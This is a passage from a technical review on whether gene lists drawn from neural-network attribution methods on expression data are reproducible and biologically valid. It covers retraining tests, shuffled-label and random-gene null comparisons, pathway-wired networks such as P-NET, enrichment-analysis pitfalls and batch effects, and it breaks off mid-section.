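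| Shared genes | Kuncheva index | Jaccard similarity | Hamming similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.987 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.993 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.999 |

Two lists with no gene in common get a Hamming similarity of 0.987, because both leave out the same 14,800 genes.

Two runs' top-100 lists can overlap more than expected by chance and still differ in most of their genes. Random top-100 lists share four or more genes in only about one pair out of 200, so an overlap of ten is very strong evidence that two runs have something in common, but 90 of the 100 genes have still changed. The calculation also assumes that every gene is equally likely to reach the top. If a method favours highly expressed genes, its lists can overlap by far more than 0.67 genes even for unrelated tasks.

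Co-expression has the opposite effect. Suppose 100 pairs of nearly identical genes carry the signal, and each training run picks one gene from each pair at random. Two lists then share 50 genes on average, although both capture the same signal. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) shows that the usual measures systematically underestimate stability in such cases, and proposes a measure that accounts for the correlations. This measure suits a researcher who wants to know which process a network relies on, but one who has to choose a single gene to silence in the laboratory still needs the plain overlap.

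### Eight methods on 82 tissues

The most detailed retraining test on expression data is in *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data* (Zhao, Shao and Asmann, 2022). Zhao and colleagues trained networks to recognise 82 kinds of tissue and cell (47 normal tissues, 2 cell lines and 33 tumour types) from 19,241 genes in 27,417 samples. Some were perceptrons with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and others were convolutional networks. Convolutional networks detect local patterns in images, so the team arranged each sample's genes in a 144-by-144 square. Median accuracy was 97.8% for the perceptrons and 97.2% for the convolutional networks.

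Zhao and colleagues tested eight attribution methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Two work only on convolutional networks, so they ran the other six on the perceptrons. They compared the top 100 genes across five explanations of the same network, and across five networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy. For most methods, the top genes overlapped poorly in both comparisons. In the convolutional networks, changing the order of the genes in the square barely affected accuracy but reduced the overlap. That order is arbitrary, so a gene's rank is a model artefact if it depends on the order.

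Poor overlap between explanations of the *same* network is surprising, because integrated gradients with a fixed baseline gives the same scores every time. Much of the disagreement probably comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons. Zhao and colleagues left dropout on while they computed the scores, so each explanation described a slightly different network. In the perceptrons, about a quarter of the hidden neurons were missing each time. Some methods also used random baselines. On the perceptrons, five explanations of one network disagreed about as much as explanations of five networks did, so the low initial overlap is weak evidence about the effect of retraining. The five networks also differed slightly in their training settings, so the comparison covers more than a change of seed.

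Zhao and colleagues then looked for ways to make the scores more reproducible:

- **Adding noise to the sample** and averaging the scores, a common technique for images, made most methods less reproducible.
- **Repeating the explanation without noise** helped most methods. The gains levelled off after about 20 repeats for convolutional networks and 40 for perceptrons.
- **Changing the baseline** helped in different ways. Zeros worked best for convolutional networks, and random profiles modelled on all 82 tissues worked best for perceptrons.
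- **Averaging over separately trained networks** helped most, as it did in Janizek's simulations.

With all the improvements combined, more than 90% of the top 100 genes overlapped for most methods on perceptrons. This figure somewhat overstates reproducibility. Zhao and colleagues compared at least four averages at a time, all drawn from a pool of 60 networks, so averages of 20 networks had to share some networks. They also chose the baseline for its reproducibility, and the most reproducible baseline may not fit the biological question.

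The averaged lists fell into three groups of similar lists. Lists from convolutional networks did not overlap with those from perceptrons.

| | Perceptrons: DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and similar methods | Perceptrons: plain gradient and guided backpropagation | Convolutional networks: DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and similar methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top genes in different tissues | Mostly different | Largely the same | Mostly different |
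| Share of liver's top 100 that are tissue-specific genes | About 70% | Below 10% | Below 10% |
| Share of liver's top 100 among the 100 most expressed genes | Nearly 50% | Below 10% | Below 10% |
| Enriched gene functions | Mostly specific to the tissue | Similar in every tissue | None |

The middle column shows that reproducible scores are not necessarily specific to a tissue. The plain gradient on averaged perceptrons gave almost perfectly reproducible scores, yet it listed many of the same genes for liver, lung, ovary and pancreas. This may be because a gene with large weights into the hidden layer can have a steep slope for many tissues at once. Such a list can describe the network correctly but still be useless for learning what distinguishes liver from other tissues.

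The results for the convolutional networks are harder to explain. None of their top 100 genes stayed in the top 100 after averaging, and the new lists had no enriched functions. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of these networks. The gene order may also matter, because a convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere in the square and can distinguish genes only by their neighbours. Averaging over many orders removes the neighbours' influence and might leave little besides the gene's own expression level. Consistent with this, the averaged scores for most of these methods correlated strongly with expression, although most of the top 100 genes were not highly expressed.

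Zhao and colleagues recommend the perceptron lists in the first column because these match what biologists know about tissues. But they identified the tissue-specific genes in the same 82 tissues they used for training, so the match is evidence of an association within this dataset, not independent confirmation.

### Networks with pathways as hidden nodes

Some researchers try to make networks easier to interpret by giving each hidden neuron a biological name. Each neuron in one layer stands for a gene or a pathway, and it receives input only from the genes or smaller pathways that a database assigns to it. A pathway layer computes

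$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((M\odot W)x+b\big),$$

where $M_{pg}$ is 1 if gene $g$ belongs to pathway $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Links that the database does not contain therefore stay at zero. Attribution methods can then score the pathways as well as the genes. Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025), in *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, reviewed 86 papers on such networks. More than half used gene expression, and 46 were about cancer.

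A named neuron need not do what its name suggests. Suppose pathway P contains genes 1 and 2, pathway Q contains genes 2 and 3, and the network computes

$$P=x_1+t\,x_2,\qquad Q=(1-t)\,x_2+x_3,\qquad f=P+Q.$$

The output is $x_1+x_2+x_3$ for every $t$ between 0 and 1. If all three genes have the value 1 and the baseline is zero, each gene scores 1 whatever $t$ is. But pathway P scores $1+t$ and pathway Q scores $2-t$, so P ranks first in a network with $t=1$ and Q ranks first in a network with $t=0$. No training data can show which pathway matters more, because both networks always make the same predictions.

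*The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* (2026) demonstrates this problem experimentally. One network generates noiseless data, and a second network with the same wiring learns to reproduce its outputs. The second network can match the outputs perfectly and still fail to recover the first one's gene-to-pathway weights or pathway activations. This happened in classification, regression and survival tasks. Gene scores from integrated gradients or Shapley values are safer here, because they depend only on a network's outputs and would be the same for both networks. A ranking of pathways therefore needs more support than a ranking of genes from the same model.

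Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, found a similar problem when retraining networks. In a simulation with two interchangeable hidden nodes, the nodes' weights had a correlation of −0.79 across training runs, so when one was high, the other was usually low. Dropout, which switches off nodes at random during training, raised the correlation to 0.99 because the network could no longer depend on either node alone. They then trained a network on single-cell expression data to distinguish T cells stimulated through their receptor from unstimulated ones. Dropping out 10% of nodes raised the median correlation of node weights between runs from 0.737 to 0.912, with almost no loss of accuracy.

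Fortelny and Bock describe a second problem, which retraining cannot reveal because it comes from the network's wiring. In another simulation, node A had links to two lower nodes and node B to eight. They gave the network artificial data in which every input predicted the output equally well, but B still received the higher weight. If every link has the same strength, B passes on four times as much signal as A, whatever the random seed.

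### Retraining P-NET

*Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) applied these ideas to P-NET, one of the best-known networks of this kind. P-NET predicts from a patient's tumour DNA whether a prostate cancer has spread. Its inputs are mutations and changes in the number of copies of each gene, not expression levels, so the size of the effects may differ in expression classifiers. It contains 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways in six layers. The data come from 1,013 patients, and the importance scores were calculated with DeepLIFT.

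The published P-NET rankings came from a single training run. Esser-Skala and Fortelny repeated the training 50 times with different random seeds and got comparable accuracy each time. Many scores stayed close to the published ones, but a considerable number did not. In each of the last two layers, the published network's top node ranked second in the new runs. A second model, DTox, which predicts the toxicity of chemicals, was far less stable. The correlation between the scores from two runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, which is nearly a complete reversal. Such tests were rare at the time. Of 25 similar models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, only one came with repeated training runs and only one with a comparison to shuffled labels.

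They then trained P-NET on two kinds of control data, about 50 times each.

In the control data, every gene was mutated and amplified in every patient whose cancer had spread, and normal in every other patient. Each gene therefore predicted the outcome perfectly, so any difference between nodes' scores had to come from the network. Some nodes consistently scored much higher than others. The highest scores from the real data far exceeded the control scores, but many lower-ranked nodes scored no higher on the real data than on the control.

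**Shuffled labels.** Esser-Skala and Fortelny kept the real genetic data but assigned the labels "spread" and "not spread" to patients at random. The network then did no better than guessing on new patients, with an area under the ROC curve close to 0.5. Even so, the importance scores were reproducible from run to run and about as large as those from the real labels. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.48.

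With both real and shuffled labels, a node's importance correlated strongly with its position in the network. Nodes scored higher if signals from many other nodes could reach them, or if they lay on many of the shortest paths between other nodes. P-NET corrects its scores for the number of direct links a node has, but not for longer paths.

An artefact can therefore appear in every run. Fifty runs may all rank the same pathway first because they share the same wiring. Averaging over more runs estimates the artefact more precisely but does not reduce it.

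To correct for the wiring, Esser-Skala and Fortelny put the scores on a common scale and subtracted each node's average score with shuffled labels from its average score with real labels. AR, the gene for the androgen receptor, kept a high score, which makes sense because androgens drive prostate cancer. MDM4, which the P-NET team had also tested in the laboratory, stayed above zero. TP53, probably the most famous cancer gene, fell below zero, meaning it scored lower with the real labels than with shuffled ones.

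A negative score means that this network would have ranked TP53 highly even with shuffled labels, so the high rank is not evidence that the gene is relevant to prostate cancer. TP53 may still be relevant. The wiring may not be the only reason for the high rank, because the shuffled data still contain the real mutations. A gene that is mutated in many patients gives a network more opportunity to fit random labels.

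Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancers from another dataset. Correlations between the scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. Esser-Skala and Fortelny take this drop as a sign that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer. The wiring was the same in all four networks, so it must have contributed to the original similarity. But the drop alone is weak evidence that the corrected scores are right, because subtracting a noisy estimate also lowers correlations. If only noise remained, the correlations would fall to about zero. Some of the lost similarity could also have been real, since different cancers may spread by similar mechanisms.

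### Shuffled labels and untrained networks for gene lists

In an ordinary perceptron every gene connects to every hidden neuron, so no gene has a better position than another. The scores can still contain a stable part that has nothing to do with learning. Integrated gradients multiplies a gene's difference from the baseline by its average slope. In an untrained perceptron the weights are random, and the slopes have practically the same distribution for every gene. Averaging the absolute scores over many untrained networks therefore gives

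$$\overline{|\phi_i|}\approx c\,|x_i-x'_i|,$$

with the same constant $c$ for all genes. This ranking is extremely stable. If the sample is a tumour and the baseline is healthy tissue, the top genes are those whose expression differs most between the two. The list could look like a convincing set of cancer genes although none of the networks had learned anything.

Researchers have used random weights for longer to test explanations of image classifiers. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the attribution maps changed. If a map stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned. Plain gradients passed this test, but guided backpropagation, which sends only positive signals back through the network, failed. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer*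 (2023) likewise warns that even untrained networks can produce attribution maps that appear meaningful.

Later criticism has made the test less decisive than it first seemed. A method that returned pure noise would pass it, so passing is weak evidence of faithfulness. The plain gradient passed Adebayo's test, but in the study by Zhao and colleagues it still gave much the same genes for every tissue. Failing is ambiguous too, because a network with random weights still responds to its inputs, and genes far from the baseline move its output more. In the formula above, integrated gradients describes each untrained network correctly, yet its gene list would resemble one from a trained network.

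Untrained networks are more useful as a null comparison. If 60 of a study's top 100 genes also rank in the top 100 in untrained networks with the same baseline, training explains at most the other 40. This comparison could show how much of the 90% overlap for Zhao and colleagues' perceptrons comes from the expression values, which are the same in every run.

Shuffled labels make a stricter comparison because the network still trains on real expression data, and only the link between genes and classes is missing. A gene keeps any advantage it has from varying a lot or from rising and falling with many other genes. Each run should have its own shuffle, because networks trained on the same shuffled labels can agree simply by fitting the same chance patterns.

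Fifty shuffles are enough to reveal a general bias but too few to confirm individual genes. A gene with no real signal has a 1 in 51 chance of scoring higher with the real labels than in all 50 shuffled runs. Among 15,000 such genes, about 294 would do so, nearly three times as many as a top-100 list can hold. Even a gene that passes with thousands of shuffles could score highly because of how the laboratory processed the samples, since shuffling the labels also breaks any link between the labels and the processing.

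### Replacing real pathways with random ones

If the biological wiring of a network like P-NET matters, the network should perform worse with random wiring. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, tested this on 15 published models, including P-NET. They replaced the biological links with random ones, keeping the number of links per neuron the same, and trained both versions of each model on 20 random splits of the data.

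None of the 15 models predicted significantly better with real pathways than with random ones, and three predicted slightly but significantly better with random ones. P-NET reached an area under the curve of 0.899 with real pathways and between 0.887 and 0.896 with random ones, a difference smaller than the variation between splits. Caranzano and colleagues conclude that these models benefit from having few connections, not from having the right ones.

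However, Selby and colleagues cite a study by Pedersen and colleagues in which random connections clearly reduced P-NET's performance. Fortelny and Bock also generally got worse predictions from their T cell network after shuffling its links. Differences in how the links were randomised may explain some of the disagreement between studies, for example whether each neuron kept the same number of links. It is still unclear whether real pathways improve prediction, and any benefit may depend on the model and the data.

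Caranzano and colleagues also compared the explanations for four models. In DeepKEGG, which predicts whether a cancer will return, the top 100 features included 21 known tumour-related ones with real pathways and 20 with random pathways. In PINNet, which uses gene expression to classify Alzheimer's, known Alzheimer's genes had significantly higher scores with both real and random pathways. So finding known disease genes among a network's top features is no evidence that its pathways are meaningful.

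For the other two models, PASNet and BINN, they report rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.56 between the feature scores of the real and random versions, which they consider moderate to strong similarity. These numbers are hard to judge without the correlation between two training runs of the same version. If that were also about 0.5, the wiring would make no difference to the ranking, whereas 0.95 would mean it makes a large difference.

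Fortelny and Bock found even more misleading agreement in their T cell networks. Networks with shuffled links ranked known regulators of the T cell receptor about as highly as the real network did, even when the shuffled networks were trained on the artificial data in which every gene was equally informative. This is probably because the shuffling preserved the network's overall structure, and well-studied regulators tend to have many links in databases. The real network ranked among the best only after they subtracted the scores obtained with the artificial data.

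Databases also contain false links, which is a milder problem than entirely random wiring. *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* (Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that such networks can remove false links during training. This is compatible with the results of Caranzano and colleagues, because a network can discard a false link more easily if the true ones are still there. Removing false links doesn't resolve the ambiguity between P and Q, where every link is correct and the ranking of the two pathways still depends on the random seed.

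## Agreement with known biology and with random genes

Few researchers retrain their networks or shuffle the labels before publishing a gene list, and far more check whether familiar genes rank near the top. Zhou and colleagues, who compared five attribution methods on DNA sequence models, also surveyed how researchers check explanations in genomics. They collected 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 whose abstracts mention an explanation method together with genomic, protein or expression data. They used a language model to identify how the explanations in each paper had been validated. One of them checked 100 randomly chosen papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the language model's answers.

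Of the 3,575 papers, 86% used only one explanation method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection, meaning someone looked at the result and judged whether it made sense. Only 2.81% (about 100 papers) tested the explanation in laboratory experiments. The survey covers much more than expression classifiers, so the percentages for expression classifiers alone may differ.

Most of the papers presented one to three examples where the explanation agreed with known biology, typically without saying how many others the authors had examined. Such examples are easy to find, because even if an attribution method ranks a known disease gene first in only 5% of samples, a study of 1,000 tumours has about 50 to choose from. A gene list can also hardly fail an informal check, because researchers can count a familiar gene as confirmation and present an unfamiliar one as a discovery. Zhou and colleagues instructed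 their language model not to count such discoveries as reported failures.

### Marker genes in blood and brain cells

A stricter test is to fix the known genes in advance and score every sample. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, whose study also includes the synthetic network of 128 genes, did this for cell types. Their known genes were *markers*, genes whose expression is characteristic of a cell type. They used two datasets. One has about 61,000 blood cells from 106 donors, in 4 types and 22 subtypes. The other has about 61,000 nuclei of brain cells from 623 donors, in 7 types.

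Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used scGPT and Cell2Sentence, a family of adapted language models that read a cell as a list of gene names sorted from highest to lowest expression. They left these pretrained models unchanged and trained a single linear layer on top to recognise the cell types. They then scored each gene with layer-wise relevance propagation, which had been the most faithful attribution method in an earlier masking test. In that test, integrated gradients came close on the smallest Cell2Sentence model but did worse than a random ranking on scGPT.

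To measure how near the top the markers were, they used average precision:

$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_i (R_i-R_{i-1})\,P_i .$$

The precision $P_i$ is the share of the first $i$ genes in the ranking that are markers, and the recall $R_i$ is the share of all markers that are among those $i$ genes. Suppose a cell type has three markers, in positions 1, 2 and 10. The precision at those positions is 1, 1 and 0.3, so the average precision is 0.77. With 1,000 genes, a random ranking would score about 0.01.

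Relevance scores recovered the markers better than chance for every model and task, and far better than ranking the genes by expression. This is good evidence that the predictions draw on recognised markers. For the blood subtypes, average precision was also higher when the prediction was correct than when it was wrong. The models made at most five errors each on the broader cell types, too few for the same comparison. The difference in the blood subtypes is harder to interpret. Weak marker expression makes a cell difficult to classify and also leaves less marker expression for the method to assign relevance to, so it could explain both the wrong predictions and their lower precision.

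The markers were not fully independent of the data. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues collected candidates from outside databases without looking at the models' predictions, but then assessed each candidate's expression in the same cells, including whether it differed between types. Biologists also commonly use marker genes to label cells in the first place. The test therefore shows that the models use genes that distinguish these labels, but this association provides little evidence about whether those genes determine a cell's type.

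Rezaei Jafari and colleagues caution that a gene could score highly because it comes early in the input rather than because it is informative, since Cell2Sentence sorts genes from highest to lowest expression. When they divided the 200 most highly expressed genes into ten equal groups, relevance was concentrated in the first groups and declined steadily, most of all in the largest model. This pattern doesn't prove that the model relies on position, because highly expressed genes may be more informative.

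A known marker gene can also influence a model mainly through its interactions with other genes. Some closely related T cell subtypes share markers, such as CCL5 and GZMA. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues split the relevance of these shared markers into a part that involves only the markers and a part that comes from interactions with the rest of the cell. The part from the markers alone was close to zero. In a list of important genes for either subtype, CCL5 and GZMA would seem to agree equally well with known biology, even though their contribution depends on hundreds of other genes.

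### Six methods on 15 cancers

Zuo and colleagues tested gene lists against both patient survival and databases. They trained networks to predict survival in 15 cancers, using 6,248 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) and 2,000 genes with high variance as inputs. Repeated cross-validation produced 50 networks per cancer. The median C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model puts in the right order of risk, was 0.622, where guessing would give 0.5. For each network and each of six attribution methods, they examined the top 100 genes in three ways:

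- They counted the *prognostic* genes, those associated with survival at $p<0.05$ when a Cox regression (a standard survival model) tests one gene at a time.
- They counted matches in four databases of cancer genes and drug targets. One gene can match up to four times.
- They measured stability across the networks with the Kuncheva index.

DeepSHAP, the version of Deep SHAP in a standard software library, found the most prognostic genes and was the most stable. Relevance propagation had the most database matches. Permutation importance had the fewest database matches and was the least stable. These three methods had the following medians over the 15 cancers.

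| | DeepSHAP | Relevance propagation | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prognostic genes in the top 100 | 37.5 | About 26 | About 29 |
| Database matches | Second of six methods | 139.5 | 122 |
| Stability | First of six | Third of six | Last, with an index of about 0.02 |

Two random lists of 100 genes drawn from 2,000 share 5 genes on average. An index of 0.02 corresponds to $5+0.02\times 95\approx 7$ shared genes, so permutation importance picked almost entirely different genes each time. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the unrealistic samples that shuffling creates. Redundancy alone could have the same effect, because co-expressed genes all get low permutation importance and their order then depends on noise.

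Zuo and colleagues conclude that stability can be used as a practical proxy for biological validity. Their main evidence is that more stable explanations contained more prognostic genes, even after adjustment for the models' C-index. But the cancer itself could produce this correlation. If a large share of genes is strongly associated with survival in a given cancer, models trained on different splits will rank the same strongest genes highly, and any list of genes will contain many prognostic ones. Adjusting for the C-index removes only part of this effect.

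Zuo and colleagues' own comparison of methods is also evidence against the claim. Permutation importance was almost completely unstable, but it found slightly more prognostic genes than relevance propagation, which was moderately stable. Permutation importance also got 87% as many database matches as the best method. If its lists are close to random draws from the 2,000 inputs, its results are roughly what random genes would achieve. On that assumption, DeepSHAP finds about 1.3 times as many prognostic genes as random lists, and relevance propagation finds about 1.1 times as many database matches. Including random lists in the comparison would have settled the question, but Zuo and colleagues did not do this. Low stability may suggest that a list is unreliable, but the networks with shuffled labels described earlier also gave reproducible scores, so a stable list is not necessarily biologically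 valid.

Another weakness of using the count of prognostic genes to measure validity is that ranking genes by their Cox $p$-values, without any network, would always produce the highest possible count. Zuo and colleagues also do not say whether they ran the Cox tests on patients held out from training. If they used the training patients, a chance correlation between a gene's expression and survival could make the gene both rank highly and pass the Cox test.

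### Random genes that predict survival

*Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) shows that such tests can mislead without a null comparison. It examined *signatures*, sets of genes whose combined expression is supposed to reflect a biological process. Hundreds of cancer studies had argued that a process matters in patients because its signature predicts their survival.

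Venet and colleagues tested every signature the same way. They used principal component analysis to reduce its genes to one number per patient, the weighted sum that varies most between patients. They then split the patients at the median of this number and compared survival in the two halves. Their main data came from 295 breast cancer patients at the Netherlands Cancer Institute.

Venet and colleagues began with three signatures that have no plausible connection to cancer: the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the location of skin cells on the body, and social defeat in the brains of mice. All three were significantly associated with survival. The same was true of 67% of 1,890 gene sets from MSigDB, a large database of published signatures and pathways. When they replaced each of these sets with the same number of random genes, the share rose to 77%. Over 90% of random sets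 with more than 100 genes were significant.

They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. For 28 of the 47, the association with survival was not significantly stronger than for the random sets, and for 11 it was weaker than for the median random set. In a second cohort, associations were weaker overall, and the published signatures did no better against random genes. At least 60% of them failed this comparison in both cohorts, whether the outcome was death or relapse.

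Venet and colleagues attribute this to proliferation, the rate at which tumour cells divide, which doctors have long known to predict survival in breast cancer. They found the 1% of genes that correlate best in healthy tissues with PCNA, a gene involved in copying DNA, and used the median expression of these 131 genes as an index of proliferation. In the tumours, 58% of all genes correlated significantly with this index. When they used regression to remove the index from every gene's expression, the signatures lost most of their association with survival. Deleting the known cell-division genes from a signature did not have this effect, because many other genes carry the same information.

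A little algebra shows why larger random sets do so well. Suppose every gene has a correlation $r$ with proliferation and otherwise varies independently. The average of $m$ such genes then has a correlation with proliferation of

$$\frac{r\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{1+(m-1)r^2}} .$$

With $r=0.2$, this gives the following values.

| Genes in the set | Correlation of their average with proliferation |
|---|---|
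| 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.90 |

A hundred genes that are each almost useless alone can therefore measure proliferation well together. Some genes rise with proliferation and others fall, but principal component analysis can give them opposite signs so that they don't cancel out. The same can happen with the top 100 genes from a neural network, so a score that combines them and predicts survival is weak evidence that the network found special genes, unless 100 random genes from the same data do clearly worse.

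### Replies and hidden subtypes

Later researchers mostly accepted the result and argued about its meaning. Ng, Weigelt and colleagues (2012), in *Prognostic signatures in breast cancer*, stress that a signature can be useful in the clinic without revealing anything about the disease's mechanism. Venet and colleagues agree, and warn that their own analysis doesn't show that proliferation drives breast cancer, since it is as correlational as the studies they criticise. Goh and Wong (2018), in *Why breast cancer signatures are no better than random signatures explained*, report that random sets predict less well without proliferation genes, but that almost all genes correlate with proliferation to some extent. They found the same problem in other cancers and, less severely, in diseases that do not involve rapid cell division.

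Shimoni (2018), in *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival*, doubts that proliferation is the whole explanation. Shimoni tested 5,000 random sets of 64 genes in each of 34 TCGA datasets. If the sets were uninformative, about 5% would be significant. In 17 datasets the share was significantly higher, as in four of these five examples:

| Cancer | Significant random sets | After adjustment for proliferation |
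|---|---|---|
| Ovarian | 4% | 4% |
| Breast | 21% | 14% |
| Liver | 34% | 4% |
| Lower-grade glioma | 80% | 66% |
| Lower-grade glioma and glioblastoma combined | 99% | 88% |

The adjustment removed the effect in liver cancer but not in most of the others. Shimoni proposes that many datasets mix subtypes of a disease. If two subtypes differ in the expression of thousands of genes and also in survival, almost any set of genes will separate the subtypes and so predict survival. The combined glioma data fit this idea, because glioblastoma is much deadlier than lower-grade glioma. When Shimoni divided the biased datasets into 106 clusters of similar samples, 65 lost the bias, compared with 32 when samples were assigned at random to groups of the same sizes. Associations are harder to detect in smaller groups, but the difference between 65 and 32 suggests that subtypes matter too.

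In breast cancer, 21% of random sets were significant in the TCGA data, a much lower share than Venet and colleagues found for large sets in the Dutch patients. A null comparison from one cohort therefore cannot replace one from another. The significant random sets do contain real information about survival, although thousands of other sets contain it too. In most of the biased datasets, a random set that predicted survival in one half of the patients was significantly more likely than others to predict it in the other half.

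### How many genes are prognostic in lower-grade glioma?

In the benchmark by Zuo and colleagues, DeepSHAP did best in lower-grade glioma, a brain tumour, where a median of 96 of the top 100 genes were prognostic. Shimoni's figures suggest that far more than 5% of genes would pass this test by chance, which would make the result less impressive, though the figures apply to sets of 64 genes rather than single genes.

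Using 70% of the TCGA glioma samples, *A Whole Exon Screening-Based Score Model Predicts Prognosis* found that 3,432 of 32,622 genes (10.5%) were associated with survival at $p<0.001$, about a hundred times as many as chance would produce. Many more must pass the looser threshold of 0.05, about a third of all genes if the test statistics follow a normal distribution wide enough to produce the 10.5%.

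The share is probably higher among the inputs that Zuo and colleagues used, because they kept only variable genes that appear in MSigDB. *Survival Genie, a web platform for survival analysis* tested 4,383 genes from MSigDB's "hallmark" sets, which represent well-known processes, and reported that most were associated with poor outcomes in lower-grade glioma. A random list of 100 inputs might therefore contain from 33 to more than 50 prognostic genes. DeepSHAP's 96 is still clearly higher, but by a factor of two or three rather than nineteen.

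*A pan-cancer analysis of prognostic genes* found that the number of prognostic genes also varies across 16 TCGA cancers. Counts of 96 in glioma and 30 in another cancer could therefore represent the same improvement over random genes. A high count of differentially expressed genes in the breast tumour data may likewise be little improvement over random genes, because around 90% of all genes pass those tests.

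### How enrichment analysis can mislead

*Enrichment analysis* tests whether a gene list overlaps a known set, such as a pathway, more than chance would produce. If $K$ of $N$ genes belong to the set, the probability that a random list of $k$ genes contains at least $x$ of them is

$$p=\sum_{i\ge x}\frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{k-i}}{\binom{N}{k}} .$$

This includes a null comparison, but the result depends on $N$, which should count only the genes that could have appeared in the list, called the *background*. Suppose a database contains 500 cancer genes out of 20,000, and a study keeps only the 2,000 most variable genes, which include 150 of the 500. The study's top-100 list contains 8 cancer genes.

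| Background | Cancer genes expected in a random list | Probability of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 genes | 2.5 | 0.004 |
| The 2,000 genes the network received | 7.5 | 0.48 |

The list is an ordinary random list that appears significantly enriched only when tested against the wrong background. The apparent enrichment comes from the choice of the 2,000 inputs, which preceded any training.

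**Well-studied genes** cause a similar error that the correct background does not remove. Databases record only what somebody has investigated. Suppose a database links 30% of well-studied genes to cancer, but only 3% of the others. A list of 100 genes would then have about 19 matches if 60 of them were well studied, and about 8 if 20 were, even if both lists were equally relevant to the disease. An attribution method that favours highly expressed genes may gain an advantage this way, if biologists have studied those genes more. This may partly explain the result for relevance propagation in the benchmark by Zuo and colleagues. Its top genes each matched more databases, but fewer distinct genes had any match. Zuo and colleagues infer that the method favours common, well-known cancer genes. A fairer null would use random genes with similar expression levels and numbers of publications.

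Co-expression makes the $p$-values too small, because the formula assumes that each gene enters the list independently. If 50 genes of a pathway rise and fall together, a chance correlation with the class can lift many of them into the top 100. Repeating the whole analysis with shuffled labels, including training and attribution, accounts for co-expression. Testing many gene sets also produces false positives. At a threshold of 0.05, testing a random list against the 1,890 MSigDB sets that Venet and colleagues used would give about 95 significant results without correction for multiple testing.

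**Circular use of databases** occurs when the same knowledge helps both to produce a gene list and to confirm it. A network whose connections come from a pathway database will tend to highlight genes with many entries in that database. *Removing the association of random gene sets and survival time in cancers* (Maghsoudi, Aghdam and Eslahchi, 2023) describes a less obvious problem. The researchers started with random sets of genes that happened to predict survival. They split the patients by their expression of a set, replaced the set with the genes that differed most between the two halves, and repeated these steps until the set stopped changing. In breast cancer, 6,000 runs of this procedure produced only 295 different genes. Adjusting the data for such genes eliminated the excess of significant random sets in 8 of 17 cancers and reduced it in the other 9.

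Maghsoudi and colleagues take the biological coherence of these genes as support for their method. In a protein interaction database, the breast cancer genes had 810 links to each other, compared with 84 expected by chance. But the database uses co-expression as one source of evidence for links, and the procedure selects genes that change together across patients, so some of the 810 links may simply reflect how the genes were selected. The genes were also strongly enriched for associations with breast cancer. This shows that an analysis can start from random genes and still produce a convincing cancer list, because it converges on the strongest patterns in the tumours.

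A gene list that is strongly enriched for known disease genes can still be a poor choice for prediction. Balan and Feng (2026), in *Mamba-SSM with LLM Reasoning for Feature Selection*, trained a network to separate breast tumours from healthy tissue and ranked 5,000 genes by their gradients. The top 50 contained 16 of 101 known breast cancer genes, while chance would give about one. When they retrained the network on these 50 genes, the area under the ROC curve was 0.832, compared with 0.903 for all 5,000. A language model then reduced the 50 genes to 17, and the area rose to 0.927, even though the model had discarded 10 of the 16 known genes.

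The experiment used a single data split with only about 23 healthy test samples, so the difference between 0.903 and 0.927 could be due to chance. The network was also weak for this task. The simple perceptron of Bontonou and colleagues exceeded 99% balanced accuracy on it. The language model made factual errors in explaining its choices. It kept ITGAL as a member of the TNF receptor family with links to breast cancer, but ITGAL is an adhesion molecule of immune cells with no documented role specific to the breast. It also placed LMX1B, a gene active in kidney and nerve tissue, in the wrong gene family and linked it to hormone-sensitive breast cancer.

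## Technical artefacts in real datasets

A gene list can be faithful to the network, stable across training runs and full of genes that differ between the classes, and still mostly reflect how laboratories prepared the samples. Measured expression depends on the handling of the tissue, the kit that extracted the RNA, the machine that sequenced it and the software that counted the reads. Biologists call systematic differences between groups of samples that were processed separately *batch effects*. These mainly add noise if every batch contains both classes in the same proportions, but they help to predict the class if one class comes mostly from one batch.

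### A gene that identifies the laboratory

Suppose laboratory 1 processed 900 tumours and 100 normal samples, and laboratory 2 processed 100 tumours and 900 normal samples. Gene G is unrelated to cancer, but the handling in laboratory 1 raises its measured level by 2 units, far more than it varies otherwise. Gene R is 1 unit higher in tumours, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and both laboratories measure it correctly. A classifier that uses one of these genes, with a threshold halfway between its two levels, has the following balanced accuracy.

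| Test samples | Gene G | Gene R |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out samples from both laboratories | 90% | 69% |
| Samples from laboratory 1 only | 50% | 69% |
| Samples from a new laboratory | 50% | 69% |

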